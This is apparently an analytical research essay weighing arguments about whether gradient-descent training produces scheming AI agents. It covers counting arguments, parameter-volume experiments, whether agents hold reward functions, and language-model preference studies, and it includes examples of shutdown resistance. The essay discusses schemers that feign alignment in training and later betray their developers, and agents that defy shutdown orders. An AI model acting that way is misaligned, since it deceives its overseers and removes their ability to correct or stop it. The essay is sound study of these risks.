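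Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and endorses a different one. The strict argument assumes that gradient descent is about equally likely to pick any of the high-scoring models, which he doubts because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could matter to training. Suppose we want to guess where Bob ate in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have eaten it even though there are more Chinese restaurants. If we don't know what he prefers, we might spread our probability over cuisines instead of restaurants, though Carlsmith doesn't think the number of restaurants is irrelevant.

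The version that persuades Carlsmith is the one he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further reason to think training won't select one. He admits that this is "not especially principled", and wonders in a footnote whether he finds the possibility salient mainly because people around him take it seriously. The number of possible goals still matters somewhat to this argument. For example, a model could also perform well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but he wouldn't give that specific goal much weight without a special reason. His overall estimate, which he says comes from his gut, is a probability of about 25% that standard methods would produce a schemer, if they produce a capable, goal-directed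 model that understands its own situation.

He also warns that counting possible outcomes can hide how strongly a process selects among them. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories build cars. If there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to cancel the ratio. A large training run may have more than a million. But this only works if the steps favour the non-schemer. If the two behave identically in training and use the same amount of computation, no step favours either, and the ratio stays the same however long training runs. Carlsmith thinks schemers do need more computation, because working out how to play along takes extra reasoning, and he regards this as a key source of hope.

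### The same argument about addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by applying the argument to overfitting, where the answer is known. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything on new examples. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so by the counting argument we should expect gradient descent to find one, other things equal.

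Their example uses networks that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair, a number with about 430 million digits. The training set had 992 problems. Requiring correct answers to those removes fewer than 4,300 of the digits and leaves the answers to the other 99,999,008 problems open. A function drawn at random from those that remain would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but the networks generalised to new problems.

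Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an extra reward for doing badly on a held-out set of examples. These "poisoned" networks classified nearly all their training examples correctly but got under 53% of new ones right, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. Many of the poisoned networks also had parameters close to those of the good one. So ordinary gradient descent doesn't find these bad solutions, even though some are near the path it takes.

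The addition example refutes the strict argument if that argument treats all functions, or all goals, as equally likely. Turner agreed in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, writing that the counting argument for scheming provides almost no evidence. Belrose and Pope think the example also refutes the hazy version, because people once found a hazy argument for overfitting plausible and it turned out to be wrong.

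Carlsmith replied by extending the Bob example. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf. It was still reasonable, before we knew that, to expect him to see a film, and we learn little from the golf about whether he had Chinese food last Saturday.

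That seems right for one afternoon. But gradient descent has found the rarer option on an enormous range of tasks, where the other option was far more than ten times as numerous. If Bob had chosen the rarer option every day for years, we would stop using the number of restaurants to predict his dinner, though we still wouldn't know what he eats. The parody removes most of the support that the hazy argument got from numbers, but an observer still doesn't know which kind of model gradient descent tends to find.

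An observer in that position has no reason to be confident that schemers won't appear. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Moving from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) requires evidence about 333 times as likely if training avoids schemers as if it produces them. This is only a rough guide, because the two estimates don't cover exactly the same systems. Discrediting a count of possible goals doesn't provide that evidence. As Carlsmith points out, one would have to name a property that gradient descent favours, show that it explains why networks generalise, and show that schemers lack it.

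The essay does suggest some candidates. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. This point is weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning and read them back as they work. The essay's better candidate is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest that it could get away with betrayal. Networks do learn sharp responses to small cues when training rewards them, as when a single "not" reverses an instruction, but training would never have rewarded the schemer's betrayal. But a schemer pursues the same goal before and after the betrayal, so whether it changes abruptly depends on whether we look at its behaviour or its plan.

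### Counting settings instead of functions

In the comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected version of the count. Another reader summarized the correction as saying that simpler functions correspond to more settings of the parameters. Suppose a network's only parameters are ten on-off switches. A function that depends on three of them corresponds to 2^7, or 128, settings, because the other seven can be in any position. A function that needs all ten in exact positions corresponds to one. One function of the first kind therefore has more settings than a hundred functions of the second kind combined.

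This reply succeeds against the parody. Functions that overfit can far outnumber functions that generalise and still be produced by far fewer parameter settings, so someone who counts settings needn't predict that networks overfit. It is less clear whether counting settings still favours schemers.

Think of a network's parameters as a long string of bits. Suppose that a non-schemer needs *h* bits set correctly to give it the intended goal. A schemer needs *s* bits for the extra machinery of scheming and *k* bits to hold a goal, and any of the 2^k possible goals will do. The shares of all strings are

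non-schemers: 2^(−h)

schemers: 2^k × 2^(−(s + k)) = 2^(−s)

The number of goals a schemer could have cancels out, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible goals and halves the share of settings that each goal gets. Schemers therefore have the larger share if and only if *s* is smaller than *h*. A reader in the same discussion made the point informally, noting that "pick the goal randomly at initialization" is itself a short specification.

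Carlsmith gives some figures that bear on *h*. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts such as honesty, each concept takes up a millionth of the model. A schemer doesn't save even that much, because it has to understand what its developers want to play along. The non-schemer needs extra bits only to point at the right concept. If all 10,000 concepts had labels of equal length, that would take log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits, which is less than two characters of text. On those figures, a schemer takes fewer bits to specify only if the machinery of scheming adds fewer than 13.

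Few people would expect working machinery to be that short if training had to build it from nothing. But capable agents need to plan ahead and model other people anyway, so a defender of the count can argue that we should take these abilities as given when asking about capable agents. Then *s* covers only the connection between these abilities and the agent's behaviour in training, and nobody knows how many bits that takes. Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal.

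Some readers doubted that this is still a counting argument, and one asked what counting adds once we weight everything by simplicity. Another answered that a count always needs some measure, and that under every reasonable measure the goals that generalise badly outweigh those that generalise well. The sceptic replied with the CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of the level when the coin was always there. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. Training found the intended function even though astronomically many others fit those extra episodes. Language models likewise follow instructions in other languages, although most of their instruction-following examples were in English.

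These successes are strong evidence against the claim that bad generalisations outweigh good ones under every reasonable measure, but weaker evidence about scheming. The CoinRun agent did not know it was being trained, so moving the coin could expose a wrong goal. An agent that understood its training would fetch the coin regardless of its own goal, even if the coin were moved.

### A distribution that training defines

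All these disputes are about which distribution to use, and there is one that nobody has to choose by intuition. Before training, developers set a network's parameters at random, usually by drawing each from a bell curve or a uniform distribution. They then run a particular optimiser (a version of gradient descent) on a particular dataset. If they repeated this many times with new random starts, each function would turn up in some fraction of the runs. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write this fraction as

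P_OPT(f | S)

where *f* is the function the trained network computes and *S* is the training data. In geometric terms, it is the share of starting points from which training leads to *f*.

If *D* is this distribution, the sampling assumption is true by construction, because a training run does start with a random draw. Line 1 of the argument then becomes the difficult step, because it depends on what share of *D* favours avoiding shutdown, and no theorem about permutations can determine that share.

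A simpler quantity might serve as a substitute. Suppose we never train at all, but keep drawing random parameters and throw away every network that gets a training example wrong. Let P(f) be the chance that a random network computes *f*, and P(S) the chance that it fits the data. The fraction of surviving networks that compute *f* is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if *f* fits the data, and 0 otherwise

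For example, if three functions fit the data, and random networks compute them 6, 3 and 1 times in a million, they get probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. This is Bayes' rule with random networks as the prior. It makes the corrected count precise, because a function's prior probability is the volume of parameter settings that compute it. If P_B and P_OPT are close, we can learn what training does by measuring volumes; otherwise, gradient descent favors some functions more than their volumes would predict.

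The volume hypothesis is the idea that gradient descent finds good solutions because they take up more volume in parameter space. It concerns ordinary generalisation, and its supporters would still have to measure how much volume schemers take up before they could draw any conclusions about scheming from it.

### Random networks against trained ones

Mingard and colleagues compared the two distributions on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They used 10,000 images to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, and trained it a million times from random starts. They identified each function by how it labelled 100 test images, so 2^100, or about 10^30, functions fitted the training data. To estimate P_B, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which matches a random network exactly only when the network's layers are infinitely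 wide.

If all 10^30 functions were equally likely, a typical one would mislabel about 50 of the 100 test images. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% on average and the random ones 1.61%. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. For most of these, the two probabilities agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function had a probability of 10^−30. The group found similar agreement with other optimisers, with images of clothing and with film reviews. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already reported such agreement for two variants of gradient descent.

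Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, tested it without the Gaussian process. Their method, Guess and Check, draws random parameters until a network fits every training example. They found that these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of that result to a poor choice of starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 small networks that correctly classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the earlier study's starting weights, spread evenly between −1 and 1, trained networks classified 83.6% of new images correctly and random ones 82.8%. With the starting weights that practitioners normally use, trained networks reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of random ones stayed about the same.

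The large starting weights had made the networks' outputs so large that the loss was close to zero as soon as a network classified its 16 images correctly, so gradient descent practically stopped at that point. Random networks were unaffected, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which answer such a network gives. So the apparent agreement came from comparing random networks with barely trained ones.

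Guess and Check can't handle much larger datasets, because random guessing labels 16 images correctly about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 images about once in four billion. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached larger datasets with a method from statistical physics. It used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and explored the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. The method keeps an estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and samples a combination less often the more common it is estimated to be. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give the volumes, even for combinations too rare to find by guessing. The longest run took 645 hours.

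The table gives their results for the simplest of three networks, which had about 76,000 weights and sorted images into ten classes. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the random networks' error rate by the trained networks'.

| Dataset | Training images | Random networks correct | Trained networks correct | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
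|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the dataset grows. They use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and usually found that typical solutions generalised about as well as trained ones, or better. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but on MNIST the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Between those sizes, the ratio also rose for the other two networks they tested on MNIST, but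 it fell on Fashion-MNIST. Someone worried about rare failures would care more about the ratio, and by that measure the reconciliation is only partly established.

The shape of the network also matters. Peleg and Hein found that widening the layers helped trained networks but hardly affected random ones, and that adding layers hurt both. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped random networks too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in simple settings, the volume hypothesis fails when a network is wide enough relative to its depth and holds when it is deep enough relative to its width. Volumes also depend on the data. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), adding training examples changes which solutions take up the most volume, so a given network has no fixed set of volumes.

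These studies refute the idea that gradient descent is equally likely to find any function that fits the training data, and they support the claim that much of its bias is already present in random networks. They don't support using volume in place of training when accuracy matters. In Peleg and Hein's comparison, random networks made more than four times as many errors as properly trained ones.

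### From digits to agents

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, extended volume estimates to a language model. They measured how far a trained network's parameters could move in various directions before its predictions changed noticeably, then estimated the chance that randomly drawn parameters would land in that region. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, the estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They describe the method as an improvement on earlier ones but don't know how close its estimates are to the true values.

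A commenter on the forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* made up a figure of 1 in 10^9999 for the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly. A random draw was far less likely than that to produce the language model Pythia, yet training produced it without difficulty. To predict what training will produce, we would need the ratio of friendly to unfriendly networks among those that training could plausibly reach, and nobody has measured it.

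Scherlis and Belrose also poisoned an image classifier, and found that it took up less volume than a normal one by the end of training. This agrees with the corrected count. Nora Belrose, who had argued in 2024 that counts of goals provide no evidence, here defended a version of the claim that volume in parameter space guides training. The positions are compatible because developers do sample parameters from a distribution, but they don't sample goals from one. Scherlis and Belrose still reject the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples exactly as Bayes' rule would. They endorse a weaker one, in which volume governs which of several separate regions of good solutions training reaches, but not the exact point within that region.

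Scherlis and Belrose mention detecting scheming as a possible use of volume measurements. To apply these measurements to the question about schemers, someone would first need a trained schemer and a comparable non-schemer. Even then, the measurements would cover only the neighbourhoods of those two networks, whereas the argument concerns all the schemers that training might have found.

The experiments on classifiers also tested something easier than what we want to know about an agent, because their test images came from the same collection as their training images. A network that labels new sevens correctly has extended a pattern to more cases of the same kind, while an agent that receives its first serious order to shut down may be in a situation unlike anything in its training. The few tens of functions that dominated Mingard and colleagues' results give the same labels to nearly all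 of 100 ordinary digits. They might differ completely in how they label an image of a letter, and the experiment would not have shown it.

Large agents also don't start from random parameters when developers begin rewarding them for completing tasks, which is the stage of training that matters most here. Developers have already trained the network to predict text, so the relevant volumes are those around that text-trained network. A goal could occupy a large volume among random networks and still be too far away for a few thousand steps of further training to reach. Carlsmith considers this kind of argument separately from the count. He thinks a schemer's goal might be the nearest high-scoring goal because there are so many such goals, but also that early training probably leaves a model close to the intended goal already.

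The data aren't fixed during that later stage either, because an agent learns from the results of its own actions. What it happens to try early on affects what it gets rewarded for later. We can still define P_OPT by replacing the dataset with the environment and the reward. But Mingard and colleagues needed up to a million training runs to estimate P_OPT for a digit classifier, and a developer of a large agent may complete only one.

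## Does a trained agent have a reward function to infer?

A developer who could afford a million training runs would end up with a million networks, not a million reward functions. Someone would still have to say which reward function belongs to each network. That presupposes that each network has one, which could mean any of these things:

- The network contains a representation of how good different outcomes are, and this representation guides its choices.
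- A reward function gives a short and accurate summary of what the agent does, whatever happens inside the network.
- Some reward function exists for which the agent's behaviour is optimal.

### A reward function for every policy

Every agent's policy is optimal for some reward function. If all states have the same reward *c*, every policy is worth *c*/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal. If rewards can depend on actions as well as states, we can also make a chosen policy π the only optimal one. Suppose the agent gets 1 whenever it takes the action π selects and 0 otherwise. Following π then earns 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total, and any departure from it earns less.

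Neither function helps us predict the agent's behaviour. The constant function fits whatever the agent does, and we can't write down the other one until we know what the agent would do in every state.

A prior that draws each state's reward independently from a continuous distribution rules out both functions, because it gives exact ties probability zero and its rewards can't depend on actions. But it also rules out some agents that would be easy to build. Suppose an agent paces back and forth between two states, although it could stay in either. Pacing is optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal, which the prior rules out. Such a prior therefore assumes, before we have looked at any evidence about the agent, that it pursues something.

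### What reward does in training

The training reward is the obvious candidate for a reward function inside the network. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent usually won't pursue that reward. In the methods he discusses, the agent acts and receives a reward, and an update then makes it more likely to act that way in similar situations. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and these grooves need not involve reward.

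He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to it, such as recognising and reaching for rubbish. The robot may eventually work out what the button does. But training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button, and a robot that cares about clean floors has a reason not to press it, because doing so would make the robot care about the button instead.

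Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for spreading genes, Turner says, yet people don't make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with it. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so rewarding the agent for getting the coin also selected for going to the end.

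The essay left open what happens when the agent starts out as a language model, and Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument because of that case. A language model has already learned about reward from text before it receives any, whereas he had assumed that a network would have no thoughts about reward early on for training to strengthen. He now thinks reward-seeking agents are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect them to arise spontaneously from this kind of training. A critic has also pointed out that a network trained by these methods may learn to plan, and could plan to get reward.

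Even if Turner is right about reward, his robot may still have a perfectly definite objective, namely clean floors.

### Parts of a mechanism or summaries of behaviour

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject what they call goal realism, the view that an agent's goal is a distinct thing that explains its behaviour. Realists picture a general engine for achieving goals with a "goal slot" attached, so that changing what is in the slot redirects the engine. Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism, the view that an agent learns many heuristics that different contexts trigger, and that talk of goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour.

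The dispute matters for arguments that count possible goals. If a trained agent has a slot for a goal, we can sensibly ask which goal is likely to fill it. But if a goal is a summary of the agent's behaviour, its probability depends on the probabilities of the behaviours it summarises.

One argument for reductionism is that slots are inefficient. An engine that could serve any goal has to keep information it doesn't need for its current one, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for the task at hand. This is a fair point about a network trained for one task. It is less convincing for language models, which accept a new task in every prompt, because developers want that flexibility enough to tolerate the inefficiency.

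Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective might not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that samples *N* plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 has staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, and that this plan scores best. With *N* at 10, the system chooses it about 1% of the time. With *N* at 10,000, it almost always does. The inner objective hasn't changed, and even the larger system isn't cleverly working to prevent lawsuits. This is a good warning about inferring a system's goals from its parts, although a planner that checked its plans against an accurate model of the world might behave much more as if it were pursuing its objective.

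Their other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since the frog catches the same flies either way. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise inner aim to determine, and that if the frog behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet, it is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. That seems right for frogs in their usual ponds. But people who ask about shutdown are often asking about a situation that training didn't cover, where aims that produced the same behavior in training may produce different behavior.

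### Why capable agents might be coherent

The usual argument that a capable agent will have an objective starts by showing how an agent without one can lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it C, then B, then A again. These trades leave it three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat them until the agent runs out of money.

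If an agent's preferences over a finite list of outcomes cover every pair and contain no cycles, we can give each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the higher one. If the way it treats gambles also meets some further conditions, it acts as if it maximised the expected value of these numbers. The argument is that capable agents will therefore look like agents with utility functions if they avoid needless losses.

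The argument is weak because it depends on how we describe the outcomes. An agent that pays three cents for three swaps may enjoy swapping. If outcomes can include the whole history of what happened, all behaviour is coherent, and the argument establishes only the kind of reward function that every agent has. It rules out some behaviour only if we decide beforehand what the agent may care about. It also requires someone to offer the trades, and an agent can avoid the loss by refusing them without changing its preferences.

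A more practical version of the argument, about developers rather than traders, seems better to me for trained systems. Developers train agents on long tasks, and an agent that keeps undoing its own work fails those tasks.

This gives us a reason to expect coherence about whatever affects success at those tasks, but much less reason to expect it about things that never affected the result, which may include being shut down.

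### Probable and predictive

Krakovna and Kramar took the words "probable" and "predictive" in their title from Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 theorems. Shah wants a definition of "objective" to meet two conditions before anyone bases a confident forecast on it. It should be probable, meaning we have good reason to expect future systems to have an objective in that sense, and predictive, meaning that knowing the objective tells us what the system will do in new situations. He considered several definitions and found none that met both conditions.

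| What "objective" means | Probable | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward | Yes | No |
| A measure that an explicit internal search uses to evaluate outcomes | No | Yes |
| Whatever the network loosely optimises towards | Yes | No |
| Any function, however contrived, that the agent maximises everywhere | Yes | No |
| A simple function that the agent maximises everywhere | No | Yes |
| Any function that the agent maximises in training | Yes | No |

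A "no" under "probable" means that Shah knows of no strong argument for expecting such an objective, not that it can't arise. An agent that has learned to escape loop-free mazes shows why the last row isn't predictive. It may plan a route to the exit or just follow the left-hand wall. Both methods work in training, but in a maze with loops the wall-follower can circle forever.

The training-compatible goal set belongs in that last row. Behaviour in training defines the set, but Krakovna and Kramar's forecast also depends on the agent continuing to optimise one goal from the set in new situations.

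Shah would rather drop the word and say directly what the system did in training, what we therefore expect it to do in a new situation, and why. A reader objected that the same advice would stop us talking about people's goals, which we routinely use to predict one another. Shah replied that we can draw on long experience and introspection with people, but have neither for AI systems. Researchers can at least acquire the experience.

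### Do language models have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred, and the researchers asked in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the formula

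P(x preferred to y) = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

fitted the answers as well as possible. Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If two averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 92% of the time.

A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. When these models answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The study also included two-step processes in which a starting state leads to a good or bad ending with some probability. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states better matched those implied by a reward on the endings, which is the closest the study comes to evidence of a reward function.

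Such answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared lives in the same 11 countries but let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, and it chose that answer for every pair. Without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. The ranking may be an artefact of forcing a choice, or the model may have learned to give the neutral answer whenever it can. In either case, we can't predict what the model will do from the ranking without knowing how the question will be asked.

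The order of the options can matter even more. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards. Some models chose the same reward less than 10% of the time after the options were swapped, so they were mostly choosing by position. Averaging over both orders makes such a model look indifferent between the two rewards.

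In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices among questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). Among work tasks, the trend was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero once the team left out models with a strong position bias. The models also tended to agree with one another. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like, and they chose shorter versions of tedious tasks more often than of creative ones. Developers presumably didn't train for a dislike of tedium, so this fits Turner's view that training can instil preferences that the reward doesn't describe. However, the team had no untrained versions of the models to compare.

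A harder test of coherence is whether preferences carry over to slightly different options. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses 100 ladders of seven statements, each more desirable than the one below, and has models choose between every rung and 30 other statements. Against any one of those statements, a coherent model should choose a higher rung at least as often as a lower one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the pairings of a ladder with a statement passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

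That test is strict, because a single dip among six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a dip at one step in twelve would produce a pass rate of about 59%. The position of a rung still predicted choices well on data held back from the fit. So a utility function is a useful summary of these models, but it errs in places, more often on religion and personal freedom than on the survival of species. Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size. Letting the three GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered the score of GLM-4.5.

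Preferences fitted to one kind of task also transfer poorly to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences inferred from standard questions did not consistently account for how models played strategic games. Forecasting how an agent will respond to a shutdown order requires extrapolating further.

The best evidence for an objective inside the network comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They looked for a weighted sum of a model's internal activity that would predict which tasks it prefers. On new tasks, the sum's correlation with the fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. They also controlled Gemma's choices by adding the corresponding pattern to its processing of one task and subtracting it from its processing of the other, which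 moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

But which tasks the pattern scored higher depended on the character the model was playing. When Gemma played its usual assistant, its internal score was higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, and when the researchers told it to play an evil character, the order reversed. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the characters. There does seem to be something to infer in these models, but it depends on the context as well as the network.

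### Counting policies instead

An agent that has only context-dependent tendencies still has a policy, as long as its states include the context, but no single reward function needs to explain that policy. Suppose a model plays one character in 95% of its conversations and another in the rest. The first character resists 1% of shutdown orders, and the second resists 80%. The model then resists about 5% of orders overall, and four fifths of that resistance comes from the second character.

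We could therefore replace the prior over reward functions with a distribution over policies. Training already defines such a distribution over the functions a network computes. But the behaviour that most policies show can differ from the behaviour that most reward functions favour.

At the original junction, there are four policies, one for each end state, so a uniform choice among them gives shutdown a probability of 1/4, as independent rewards do. The two methods differ if room 1 has two chairs and the agent must choose one and stay there forever. There are then five end states, and if γ is close to 1, so that the extra step hardly matters, independent rewards make shutdown best with probability 1/5. But a policy has to specify both an action at the junction and a chair in room 1, even if the agent never goes there. Two of the 4 × 2 = 8 policies shut down, so a uniform choice among policies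 still gives shutdown a probability of 1/4.

| What room 1 contains | Shutdown, by rewards | Shutdown, by policies | Room 1, by rewards | Room 1, by policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further choice | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two chairs | 1/5 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/4 |
| Four chairs | 1/7 | 1/4 | 4/7 | 1/4 |

With four chairs, most reward functions favour entering room 1, but most policies avoid it. Counting policies isn't neutral either. If instead of complete policies we count the paths the agent can take, two chairs give five paths, and shutdown's share is 1/5 again.

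The difference can be much larger when the agent makes the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the original three rooms lie at the end of a corridor with ten off switches, all leading to the same shutdown state. At each switch, the agent either presses it or walks past. With independent rewards and γ close to 1, the agent walks past all ten with probability 3/4. But only three of the 2¹⁰ × 3 = 3,072 policies reach a room, so more than 99.9% end in shutdown.

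Under the reward prior, one preference governs all ten choices, while under the uniform distribution over policies the choices are unrelated. The language models in these studies seem to fall between the two, with tendencies that mostly hold but sometimes lapse. An agent that walks past each switch with probability 99%, independently, gets past ten switches about 90% of the time but past 100 only 37% of the time. Similarly, an agent that complies with each shutdown order with probability 99%, independently, has a 63% chance of defying at least one order in 100. But if its lapses all come from one rare kind of conversation, it may defy none of the 100 orders or nearly all of them.

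## How far can an agent's behaviour narrow the distribution?

Good evidence about one agent can make up for a poor prior. If we have watched an agent accept shutdown many times, the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown should usually matter less. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns high reward.

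In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the first methods for inferring rewards from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They first characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Constant rewards always qualify, and many others usually do too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derives the condition for optimality from the fact that the reward for the present state is the same whatever the agent does next, so only the value of the next state matters. Once we fix the policy, that value is a weighted sum of rewards, so each action the agent passes up gives one linear inequality. If the agent at the junction goes to room 2, we learn that the reward there is at least as high as the reward for shutdown, room 1 and room 3. Under a symmetric prior without ties, these three inequalities rule out three quarters of the distribution,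 but they don't tell us whether the agent prefers shutdown to room 1.

### Adding a prior and a chance of mistakes

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir keep all the candidates and give each one a probability. They also allow the agent to make mistakes. If we see it take action *a*₁ in state *s*₁, *a*₂ in *s*₂ and so on, then

P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × ∏ exp(α·Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Z(sᵢ)

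Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect under *R* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. Z(*s*) is the sum of exp(αQ) over the actions available in *s*, which makes their probabilities add up to 1. The number α measures how reliably the agent optimises. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and when α is large it almost always takes the best action.

Z must be recalculated for each reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir's final formula treats it as a constant. Taken literally, the formula would let a reward function score well just by making every action valuable. Their model also assumes that the agent is trying to maximise reward rather than explore, and that its policy doesn't change.

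Ng and Russell's method returns a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the observer knows the whole policy and it is optimal, this function is the most probable one under a Laplace prior, which makes rewards near zero the most likely. Choosing that function therefore amounts to choosing a prior. They suggest different priors for other problems, including one for adventure games in which neighbouring situations have correlated rewards. In their experiments on random environments, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's were. But they had drawn the true rewards from a distribution, so the sampling assumption was guaranteed to hold.

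### Three candidates and five choices

Suppose that the agent at the junction can choose between shutdown, room 1 and room 2, and that we have narrowed its reward function to three candidates. The table gives the total value of each option.

| Candidate | Shutdown | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

We set α to about 1.39, so that the agent is four times as likely to choose an option as to choose one worth 1 less. At first the way to shutdown is locked. In five visits, the agent picks room 1 four times and room 2 once. Each choice of room 1 is four times as likely under B or C as under A, and the choice of room 2 is a quarter as likely. The five choices are therefore 4⁴ × 1/4 = 64 times as likely under B or C as under A.

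One observer starts by giving each candidate a probability of 1/3. Another starts by giving A 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The next table shows the probability each observer gives to the agent preferring some room to shutdown, which it does under A and C.

| What the observers have seen | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 70% |
| Five choices between rooms | 50% | 27% |
| 500 such choices in the same proportions | 50% | 25% |
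| Five choices between rooms, then one choice of shutdown | 6% | 2% |

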